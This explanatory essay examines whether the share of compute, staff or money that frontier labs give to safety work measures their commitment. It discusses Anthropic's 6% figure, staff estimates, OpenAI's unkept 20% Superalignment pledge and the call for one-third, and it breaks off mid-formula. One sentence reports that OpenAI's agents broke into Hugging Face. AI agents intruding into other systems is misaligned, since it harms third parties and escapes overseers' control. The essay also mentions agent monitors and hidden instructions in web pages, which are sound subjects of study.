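# Is safety's share of resources the right measure of an AI lab's commitment?

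## What does "safety's share" measure, and what are the current figures?

An AI developer's safety share is the fraction of its compute, staff or money that goes to safety work. Journalists, researchers and sometimes the developers themselves cite such fractions as evidence of how seriously a company takes the dangers of its products. A well-known example is OpenAI's 2023 promise to put 20% of its compute into safety research. Percentages are appealing because they look like something an outsider could check, unlike a general claim to care about safety. But a percentage depends on what counts as safety work and what total it is a share of, and people who quote these figures often leave one or both unstated.

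The companies in question are the frontier labs, which build models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced of them. Each divides compute, staff and money among its projects. Compute is the processing power a lab uses to train, study and run its models, and labs often count it in chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

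Money pays for both staff and compute. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion to compute for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and other expenses. Safety's share of one resource can differ from its share of another. For example, a large safety team that runs small experiments spends a lot on salaries but uses little compute.

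### Safety work and capability work

Safety work is meant mainly to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Examples include testing a model before release to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and building a monitor that checks the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) and blocks the dangerous ones. Capability work is meant mainly to make AI systems able to do more, for instance by training a bigger model on more data or writing thousands of programming exercises for a model to practise on.

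Some work is both safety and capabilities work. Labs commonly ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers they preferred. This can make the model refuse more harmful requests and also follow ordinary instructions better, which makes it a better product. The definitions use the word "mainly", so classifying this work depends on its main purpose, and two honest people in the same lab could disagree about that. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to be perfect.

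Computing safety's share requires a rule for counting work that serves both safety and capabilities, and the choice of rule can affect the figure more than the lab's actual safety effort does. For example, a hypothetical lab might use 6 of every 100 chip-hours for work that serves only safety and another 10 for work that serves both. Its safety share of compute is 6% if the mixed work counts as capability work, 11% if half of it counts as safety work, and 16% if all of it does.

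### Commitment, adequacy and outcome

People use safety's share of resources to answer three separate questions. The first is about commitment, or whether the lab cares enough about safety to give up other things for it. The second is about adequacy, or whether the effort is enough for the danger the lab is creating. The third is about the outcome, or whether the models it builds are safe.

The answers can differ. For example, a small lab that uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for safety work would have a safety share of 30%, while a large lab that uses 300 of its 10,000 units would have a share of 3%. The small lab looks far more committed, but the large lab does ten times as much safety work. Whether either amount is enough depends on how hard the lab's models are to make safe, which the percentages don't measure. The outcome is also uncertain, because the research at either lab could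 fail, and a lab that does little research of its own could use methods that others have published.

The right total to divide by also depends on the question. To measure commitment, it makes sense to divide by the resources the lab's leaders could have given to either safety or other work, which is roughly the research budget. To judge whether the effort is adequate, one has to compare it with the danger, and people disagree about whether a share of any budget can substitute for that comparison. To judge the outcome, one needs evidence about the models themselves, such as test results and incident records.

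### Anthropic's figures for compute

The most detailed public figures on compute come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs measure how much of their research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic supports the compute measure partly because outsiders could check it. The company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

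Soni reported for Reuters on the day of publication that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the figure was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13 to 20 July 2026 and lists the kinds of work that Anthropic treated as safety: alignment (making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes) and evaluations.

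Anthropic described its figures as conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. That is a fair description, since in the invented lab above the same rule gives 6% where a more generous one gives 16%. But the rule Soni describes covers only work that serves both equally. A project that leans slightly towards safety could still count in full as safety work, so 6% is a cautious estimate and not a strict minimum.

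Press accounts disagree about what the 12% measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of Anthropic's research compute that AI-driven research used, which would make it a measure of automation, not safety. Soni, Infobae and the Israeli business daily Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, treat it as safety's share of the compute behind AI-led research. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says more loosely that 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

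The safety reading is much better supported. More accounts back it, and it fits the counting rule. Anthropic called its figures, in the plural, conservative because of how it classified work that serves both purposes. That classification would affect both numbers if they are safety shares, but it would not affect the 12% if that number measured how much research AI was leading.

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that a task is "AI-led" when Claude can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The 26% is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude led in August. It is not a share of compute or a safety share, though it is easy to confuse with the other two numbers in the same announcement.

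If AI-led research is part of the research compute behind the 6% figure, it can have used no more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If the total was 100 units, safety work used 6 of them. Had AI-led research used 50 units, its 12% share for safety would have accounted for all 6. Had it used 25, safety work would have taken 3 of those, and the other 3 would have come from the remaining 75 units, a share of 4%. So unless AI-led research used very little compute, safety's share of the remaining research was noticeably below 6%. It is unclear why safety's share is higher in AI-led research. Safety researchers may hand more of their work to agents, or AI-led research may include fewer of the very large training runs that increase the total.

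Those training runs make any compute share harder to interpret. Anthropic itself pointed out, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models. A lab could therefore give its safety researchers all the compute they asked for and still report a single-digit share. A week is also a short sample. If the total includes training runs, starting a large one lowers that week's safety share even if the safety work continues unchanged.

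Anthropic also classified its own work, and outside evaluators have not yet checked the 6% figure. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures like these, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

### Counting staff

Safety staff make up at most about 3.4% of employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to an outside estimate in a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in March 2026. The columnist had asked AI labs how many safety staff they employed but received no figures, so turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at the four labs, out of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

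This number is rough and could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. It also defined safety broadly, including computer security and the protection of users' mental health alongside alignment. But a search like this would miss an engineer who spends half the week on safety tests and whose profile mentions only software.

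OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low but declined to supply a better one. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's objection was the most specific. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff there, and the company replied that safety ran through all its key teams and that the count "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. This objection is reasonable, because mixed work makes staff hard to classify, just as it does chips. It would be more persuasive with a number. The labs hold the personnel records, and if the true count were three times Glass.ai's, they could have answered the column with a share of about 10%.

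The columnist drew two conclusions from the estimate, and they need different evidence. The first is about commitment. The columnist writes of the labs' claims to put safety first that "the real measure comes from where they put their money", and a share is at least the right kind of evidence for judging that. The second is about adequacy. The columnist objects that the public must trust a few hundred people to oversee systems that their own makers think could threaten civilisation. This objection depends on the headcount of 373 rather than the 3.4% share, so it would be just as strong if the four labs had only 1,000 employees in total.

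A more recent staff figure measures growth in safety work rather than its share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, records a 77% rise from January to September in the workweeks that its researchers documented on safety and alignment, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Part of the rise came from new hires and the rest from existing researchers who changed field. This is evidence of growing effort, but it does not show whether safety's share of research time grew, because that depends on how much the total grew. If total documented research time had doubled, for example, safety's share would have fallen by more than a tenth.

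### The choice of total

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, but Ghaffary's phrase "computing resources" could mean all compute, including the large amount a lab uses to serve its customers. If research took half of a lab's compute, for example, 6% of research compute would be 3% of all compute. A critic and a spokesman could then describe the same allocation with figures that differ by a factor of two, and both would be right.

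Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025. The table applies the 6% to a real budget, that year's $4.1 billion of research compute, which gives about $246 million. This figure is also only an illustration, because the 6% comes from one week in 2026 and the budget comes from press reports about 2025.

| Total | Size of total | $246 million as a share |
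|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | 6% |
| All compute | $6.8 billion | 3.6% |
| All spending | $9.7 billion | 2.5% |

The lower rows understate safety's share, though, because they enlarge the total without counting any more safety work, as if none were done outside research. The last row leaves out the salaries of safety staff, and both leave out the compute for classifiers, the automatic filters that screen customers' requests for misuse. A hypothetical disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists these filters separately, at 4% of all compute. Adding that 4% for the lab that devotes half its compute to research raises safety's share of all compute from 3% to 7%, which is higher than its original 6% share of research compute.

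## Why might a larger share show greater commitment?

Four main arguments support treating a larger safety share as a sign of greater commitment. Safety work takes resources that a lab could have used for products. A ratio lets outsiders compare labs of different sizes. Safety work has to keep up with capability work, so their relative size matters. A lab can also promise a specific share, which outsiders can then check.

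### What a lab gives up

Labs want more chips than they can get, so giving some to safety researchers leaves fewer for other work, such as training the next product. A chief executive who gives a tenth of the research chips to safety work therefore accepts slower progress on the models the company sells. That makes the share look like good evidence of the company's priorities, and stronger evidence than a statement that safety comes first.

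Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. Such an act reveals an actor's priorities because an actor without them would not make the same sacrifice. For example, a manufacturer whose washing machines break after three years would lose a lot of money by guaranteeing them for ten. A ten-year guarantee is therefore better evidence of quality than an advertisement, which costs a bad manufacturer no more than a good one.

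A safety budget is a costly signal only to the extent that a lab indifferent to catastrophe would not have paid for it, and even an indifferent lab would pay for some safety work. Businesses avoid models that leak their data or delete their files, and the work that prevents this overlaps with alignment research. Accidents are also expensive. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic tells investors that it may discover a model's new capabilities only after release, and may then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

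The evidence of a lab's commitment is how far its safety share exceeds the share that would maximise its profit. Suppose one lab sells to hospitals and banks, and needs to devote 7% of its research compute to safety work to satisfy them. Another sells a chatbot for entertainment and needs to devote only 1%. If the first lab devotes 8% and the second 5%, the first has the larger share, but the second shows more evidence of commitment, because it exceeds its profit-maximising share by 4 percentage points and the first by only 1.

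Spending slightly more than the baseline also costs a lab little. Profit peaks at *s*₀ and, if it changes smoothly with the share, is almost flat near the peak. The lost profit is then roughly proportional to (*s* − *s*₀)², so a lab 1 percentage point above its baseline loses about a twenty-fifth of what it would lose at 5 points above. A larger share is therefore weak evidence of a lab's priorities unless it is well above the lab's baseline.

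Outsiders do not know how much a lab that cared only about profit would spend on safety, and the labs may not know either. Commercial reasons could explain most of the 6% of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety, or hardly any of it. The figure leaves out work that serves safety and capability equally, which helps a little. But research meant mainly for safety can still produce a model that customers prefer, and a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, so a lab that cared only about profit might fund such research too.

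The strength of the signal also depends on which resource the lab gives up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, and expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has committed to buy. A company with that much cash gives up little by paying another safety researcher, but it gives up more by assigning scarce chips to safety work. So for Anthropic, safety's share of compute is better evidence of commitment than its share of money.

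Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness "to pay real costs for safety". This is weak evidence of low commitment, because a company that intended to sacrifice profit would also have reasons not to dwell on it in a document for investors. But it means Anthropic passed up a chance to send a costly signal. Telling investors how much profit it would forgo for safety would have been credible because it could have made the company's shares harder to sell.

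### Comparing labs of different sizes

A lab with 5,000 employees will usually have more safety staff than a lab with 200, even if its leaders care much less about safety. Dividing the number of safety staff by the lab's total staff removes most of this advantage. Using a share also helps an outsider follow a single lab over time, since almost all kinds of spending rise when a company is growing quickly.

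*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, applies this idea to publications by comparing the fraction of each lab's published research that is about safety. It reports a clear downward trend at Anthropic. The author admits that safety's share of the underlying research may not have changed, because product teams may have become more vocal, but still concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is mostly a result of "the 2023 era". That conclusion is too strong, since more publicity for products would cause the same trend without any change in priorities.

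Comparing shares does not fully remove the effect of a lab's size, because some safety work costs about the same at any lab. For example, if testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon costs 2 units, it takes up 2% of a budget of 100 units but only 0.02% of a budget of 10,000. Two labs could run identical tests with equal care, and the smaller one would appear far more committed. Shares are therefore more reliable for comparing labs of similar size.

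### Keeping up with capability work

Capability work creates new problems for safety researchers to solve. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, make this case with 23 co-authors in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). They argue that more capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests people give them, and that larger models are harder to interpret. They accept that some problems shrink as models grow, but expect most to need dedicated research.

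If they are right, safety work can grow every year and still fall behind. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute for safety work and 94 for capability work, and each year safety work grows by 50% while capability work doubles. After two years the lab uses 13.5 units for safety and 376 for capability, so safety's share has fallen from 6% to about 3.5%. The lab could truthfully announce that it had more than doubled its safety work, and only the share would show that capability work had grown faster.

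This argument assumes that the safety work needed to hold risk constant grows in proportion to capability work. It could grow more slowly, if researchers can reuse methods from one model on the next, or faster, if old tests don't work on new models. Anyone who models the optimal share formally has to make an assumption about how fast it grows. A falling share is therefore a reason to ask whether safety work is keeping up, but it doesn't prove that safety work has fallen behind.

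Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a similar argument about the whole industry in *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*. He compares safety and security effort to butter and AI development to bread, and argues that there is too little butter for the bread. For each company, system or product, only a tiny fraction of the industry's talent and very little time go into making it safe and preventing its theft. More people and money are going into safety, but Brundage thinks the problem is getting worse because capabilities are advancing, new companies keep appearing and the pressure to release products is growing.

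Brundage considers two remedies. One is to merge AI projects, for instance into an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, so that the same safety experts have fewer projects to cover. The other is to slow development to give them more time. He says neither follows automatically from the butter metaphor. Merging projects could weaken competition, help authoritarian countries take the lead, or speed up capabilities enough to cancel out the benefit. AI might also do some of the safety work itself, adding to what the experts can do.

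Brundage's argument supports comparing safety effort with the amount of development, but a lab's safety share measures only part of what worries him. If a lab releases twice as many products with the same staff and budget, its safety share stays the same, but its safety staff have half as much time for each product. And if ten new companies enter the market with few safety experts, the industry's safety effort falls relative to its development, even though no existing lab has changed its share.

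### Promises that outsiders can check

A lab can promise to "take safety seriously" and never clearly break its word. If it promises 20% of its compute, as OpenAI did in 2023, outsiders can compare the promise with what the lab delivers, provided they can see the records and know what the 20% is a share of. A series of figures over time is even more useful, because it shows whether a lab's priorities are changing. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic will publish its new measures regularly.

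A numerical target also gives a lab an incentive to relabel its work. It could raise its reported share by counting mixed work as safety work, without reassigning any chips. An outside check therefore has to cover how the lab classifies projects as well as total chip-hours.

Some proposals for pacing also include a minimum safety share. A lab that diverts compute to safety may lose ground to competitors that don't, and a rule that binds every lab could solve this problem where a voluntary promise cannot. In an interview with BNN Bloomberg (2024), Hinton was sceptical that companies would set aside about a third of their computing resources for safety testing, but he was more hopeful if all of them had to. He also said that if one of the big companies pulled out of the race, "the others would keep going".

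However, a compulsory minimum would make the share a weaker signal of commitment, because only spending above the minimum could reveal a lab's own priorities. A government might still reasonably set a minimum, because a regulator needs labs to do the safety work whether or not they care about it.

### The call for one-third

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed the best-known target in a paper first released in October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain. They called on companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). The same year, scientists from China and the West issued a similar statement through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third" and asked governments to fund academic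 and non-profit research in at least the same proportion (IDAIS, 2023).

In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues ask major technology companies and public funders for at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets. The money would go to nine areas of research. Five of them aim to make AI reliably safe:

- overseeing AI systems and keeping them honest
- making them robust in new situations
- understanding their inner workings
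- reducing bias and including the values of the people they affect
- preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory

The other four are tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, assessment of risks to society, and defences against misuse. They would help people govern AI or limit the harm when safety measures fail.

This list is broad enough to include work on bias, which might not count as safety work under a definition centred on serious harm, and work on robustness, which also improves products. Anthropic's 6% covers a narrower range of work and is a share of research compute, whereas the one-third is a share of a research budget. These differences could explain part of the large gap between the two figures, since safety research usually needs relatively little compute.

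Bengio and colleagues support the call by arguing that the stakes are extreme and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They also describe a third of the budget as "comparable to" what funders spend on AI capabilities. That comparison is loose, because if the other two-thirds went to capability work, safety would get only half as much.

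These reasons support a quarter or a half as well as they support one-third, and the paper contains no calculation that leads to one-third. Its only reference for the request is a 2021 research agenda on unsolved safety problems. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, noted in 2023 that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. So one-third is best understood as a round number that 25 authors could agree on. It still shows how big a change they want, since an increase from 3% to 5% would clearly fall short.

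Bengio and colleagues also treat money as only part of the answer. They say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, so they want governments to be able to halt development when a model shows worrying capabilities, and developers to bear the burden of showing that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Co-author Stuart Russell said in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that the paper "calls for strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

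### The labs' response and Hinton's later proposals

No lab appears to have directly accepted or rejected the one-third figure, or proposed another. The closest they came was in 2025, when they answered questions from CBS News for its report *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Hinton had said that companies should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research, and CBS News asked the labs he had discussed what share they used. All of them said that safety was important, but none gave a number.

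Anthropic has since published one, and expects its measurements to shift if labs coordinate on pacing. It does not say by how much, or whether safety's share would rise. But if competition is holding the share down, a low share partly reflects the pressure a lab is under. Two labs whose leaders care equally about safety could report different shares because one is further ahead of its competitors and can put more resources into safety without falling behind.

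Hinton's more recent proposals rely less on safety's share of resources. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that governments should get companies to spend more time and money on safety, according to Supercar Blondie's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is 'already conscious'*. He argued that companies have a legal duty to pursue profit but no matching duty to avoid wiping out humanity. By the autumn he was asking for stricter rules, saying in Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* that companies should have to convince a regulator that an AI system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. He says this takes "about a billion dollars worth of work" for a new drug, and calls such a process "the very least we should have for AI".

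Under that system, a regulator would judge the evidence that a model is safe, and the company would have to spend whatever it took to produce that evidence. If the evidence cost $1 billion, it would take up 10% of a $10 billion budget but only 1% of a $100 billion budget. The larger company would report a much smaller safety share despite meeting the same standard.

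## What happened when OpenAI promised safety 20% of its compute?

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge appears to be the only public promise by a frontier lab to give safety a fixed share of its compute. Within a year OpenAI dissolved the team at the centre of the pledge, and people who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%.

### The terms of the pledge

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team called Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to find a way to get AI systems to do what people intend, even when the systems are much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of compute, which most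 safety research doesn't need.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised safety "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Secured to date" meant the compute OpenAI had already obtained, so chips it bought later would not add to the amount. OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver the compute, but it gave no schedule for doing so.

It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. Near the start of the announcement, OpenAI promised the 20% to the "effort" for which it was creating the team. Further down, it promised the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", to which it expected many teams to contribute. Safety work on ChatGPT would be hard to count under either wording, because OpenAI described its work on current models as separate from the new team's.

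People left out much of this detail when they repeated the promise. A South China Morning Post headline described it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### How much compute 20% could be

Suppose the chips a lab has secured when it makes such a promise supply 100 units of compute a year. Suppose also that its total compute triples every year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows safety's share of the lab's total compute under four readings of the promise.

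| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20 units in total, at 5 a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, with 17 in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Safety work would get 800 units over the four years on the most generous reading of "20% of compute" and 20 units on the least generous.

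Even the team did not know which reading was right, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), an investigation for Fortune. One of his sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year or 5% a year. It could even have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth, as in the last row of the table. On that schedule, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

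In every row but the first, safety work gets less than 1% of the lab's compute in the fourth year, even though the lab keeps its promise. The promised amount is a share of a past total, so it doesn't grow with the lab as a share of current compute would.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Instead, it received compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for projects that come up between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed these refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.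 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Many researchers compete for the same scarce chips, so a refused request means little by itself, but these refusals are more significant because the team was still far below the share OpenAI had announced. Kahn's sources were anonymous, which makes their account harder to check, but they had reason not to be named. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used that power and was changing the paperwork.

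The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to take him back. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start.

Nobody has publicly established how much compute the team received. Second-hand accounts of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation give an unconfirmed figure of 1% to 2%. The investigation looked more broadly at whether people close to Altman trusted him, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Kahn's article also mentions "1% or 2%", but only in his source's example of a possible schedule.

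### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Sutskever did not publicly criticize OpenAI and said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" until he reached "a breaking point". According to CNN (2024), he also said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. Compute was only part of his complaint, as he also thought that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

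OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. The team had published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

More safety researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained, as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He added that after the Superalignment team closed, some of its former members continued similar work on other teams.

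### OpenAI's response

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by describing a different approach to safety, which put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on developing theories for future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division so they would not work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this argument but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

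The change has some merit, since safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may spot problems sooner. But it also makes safety's share harder to measure, because there is no longer a separate team's budget to compare with the promise.

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage would be. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the promise "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He still limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had already secured, but he said it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

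In a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman restated the commitment more loosely, as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The promise sounds larger without the limit to compute secured by July 2023, but it is easier to keep because he also widened the work that could count towards it.

The original announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But their contributions were meant to go towards aligning superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. For example, suppose a lab already uses 8 of its 100 units of compute to make its current products safe. If it promises another 20 units for superintelligence alignment, its total safety compute should rise to 28 units. If it can count the existing 8 units towards the 20, it needs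 to add only 12.

### Was the 20% a useful measure?

One view is that naming a figure made it easier to hold OpenAI to its promise. Kahn could ask whether the team had received that share, and senators could ask Altman whether he would honour the commitment. The shortfall also looks like evidence of the company's priorities, since its leaders refused to give up the chips once other teams wanted them.

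That doesn't necessarily follow, because the leaders might have cared about safety but lost faith in this particular team. Their preference for testing current models fits that explanation. If so, OpenAI could have strengthened its defence by disclosing how much compute its other safety work used. It had a chance to do this when the senators wrote to it, but it didn't.

I agree with the opposing view that outsiders could learn nothing from the 20% figure in the first ten months, before insiders spoke. But that view may be too kind to the pledge, because the pledge also misled people. Anyone who ranked labs by promised safety share during that time would probably have put OpenAI first, while its managers were turning down the safety team's requests. A promise of compute becomes good evidence of commitment only when the lab hands over the chips. OpenAI could use its promise at once to attract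 researchers, whom it invited to apply in the same announcement, but would give up the chips only later, if at all.

The team also had no way to make OpenAI provide the compute. Executives controlled its quarterly budget and decided whether to grant requests for more, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. He stopped working at the company after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. A safety allocation that depends on one person's influence can be lost when that person loses an unrelated dispute.

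But the power to enforce the pledge would not have been enough without clearer terms. The team could have enforced a promise of 5 units a year and still received only 0.2% of the compute in the table's fourth year. A better promise would have reserved at least 20% of each quarter's research chip-hours for aligning future models, with an outside auditor checking the allocation records. The team could then have objected after the first quarter, and the auditor could have confirmed the shortfall without anyone having to resign.

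The second view is therefore more convincing about promised shares, but it isn't an argument against measuring the share a lab delivers. Quarterly figures for the team's compute would have exposed the problem by the end of 2023. Anthropic's 6% is unaudited, but it measures compute the company had already used.

### Commitments since 2024

Between Altman's post in August 2024 and December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have made another promise about safety's share of compute. Its newer commitments are mostly about procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It also describes monitoring OpenAI's frontier models in most settings where people use them, and preparing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

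The 20% figure came up again in August 2026 with a different meaning, when OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). If 100 units of work need another 20 for monitoring, the monitoring takes up about 17% of the total, and only for the work it covers. This spending goes toward running models more safely, so it cannot show that OpenAI has fulfilled a pledge about alignment research. It is also weak evidence of unusual commitment, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before, and even a lab that cared only about profit would want to prevent a repeat.

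Altman and Brockman have since proposed that labs prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model passes an agreed level of capability. They would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

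OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may see, which includes unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The list does not mention records of how OpenAI divides its compute. Unless the evaluators get those records too, outsiders would still depend on OpenAI or its staff to learn whether a new 20% pledge had been kept.

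## Does risk depend on safety's share or on the absolute amount spent?

An auditor with full access to a lab's records could report both safety's share of spending and the absolute amount. At a fast-growing lab, the share can fall while the amount rises, so it matters which one risk depends on. People disagree about this partly because they have different views of what safety spending buys, and partly because nobody knows how much harder each new model is to make safe than the last.

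### Shared discoveries and new hazards

On one view, safety research produces discoveries that anyone can copy. If one lab finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying and publishes the method, every other lab can use it. Economists call something like this a public good. Risk would then depend on the total amount that all labs have spent on safety research over the years. Suppose five labs each spend $100 million on different safety problems and publish everything they learn. Each lab benefits from $500 million of research, whether its own $100 million was 1% of its budget or 30%.

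Sharing research also weakens each lab's reason to pay for it. In this example, a lab that stopped contributing would save $100 million and still have the results of $400 million of research. The view fits basic research better than routine safety work, because a lab has to repeat its tests for every new model and pay for monitoring every time an agent runs. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents would cost more as use grew, even if another lab had supplied the method for free.

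A second view is that safety work has to keep up with capability work, because every advance brings new hazards in proportion. A model that learns to browse the web, for instance, needs protection from web pages that contain hidden instructions. On this view, risk depends on the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, which rises and falls with safety's share.

Required safety effort could also grow more slowly or faster than capability spending. It might grow faster, for example, because hazards combine. A model with 10 dangerous abilities has 45 pairs that someone could use together, while a model with 20 has 190. If testers had to check every pair, doubling the number of abilities would roughly quadruple the work.

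Some formal models combine these views. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. In his main scenario, this knowledge keeps its full value as models get stronger, which fits the first view. But the speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the compute in a constant 5% share doubles too, yet it adds knowledge no faster. Gan assumes this rather than deriving it from evidence about safety research.

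### A formula for adequacy

A simple formula can express all three possibilities:

adequacy = *S* / *K*ᵇ

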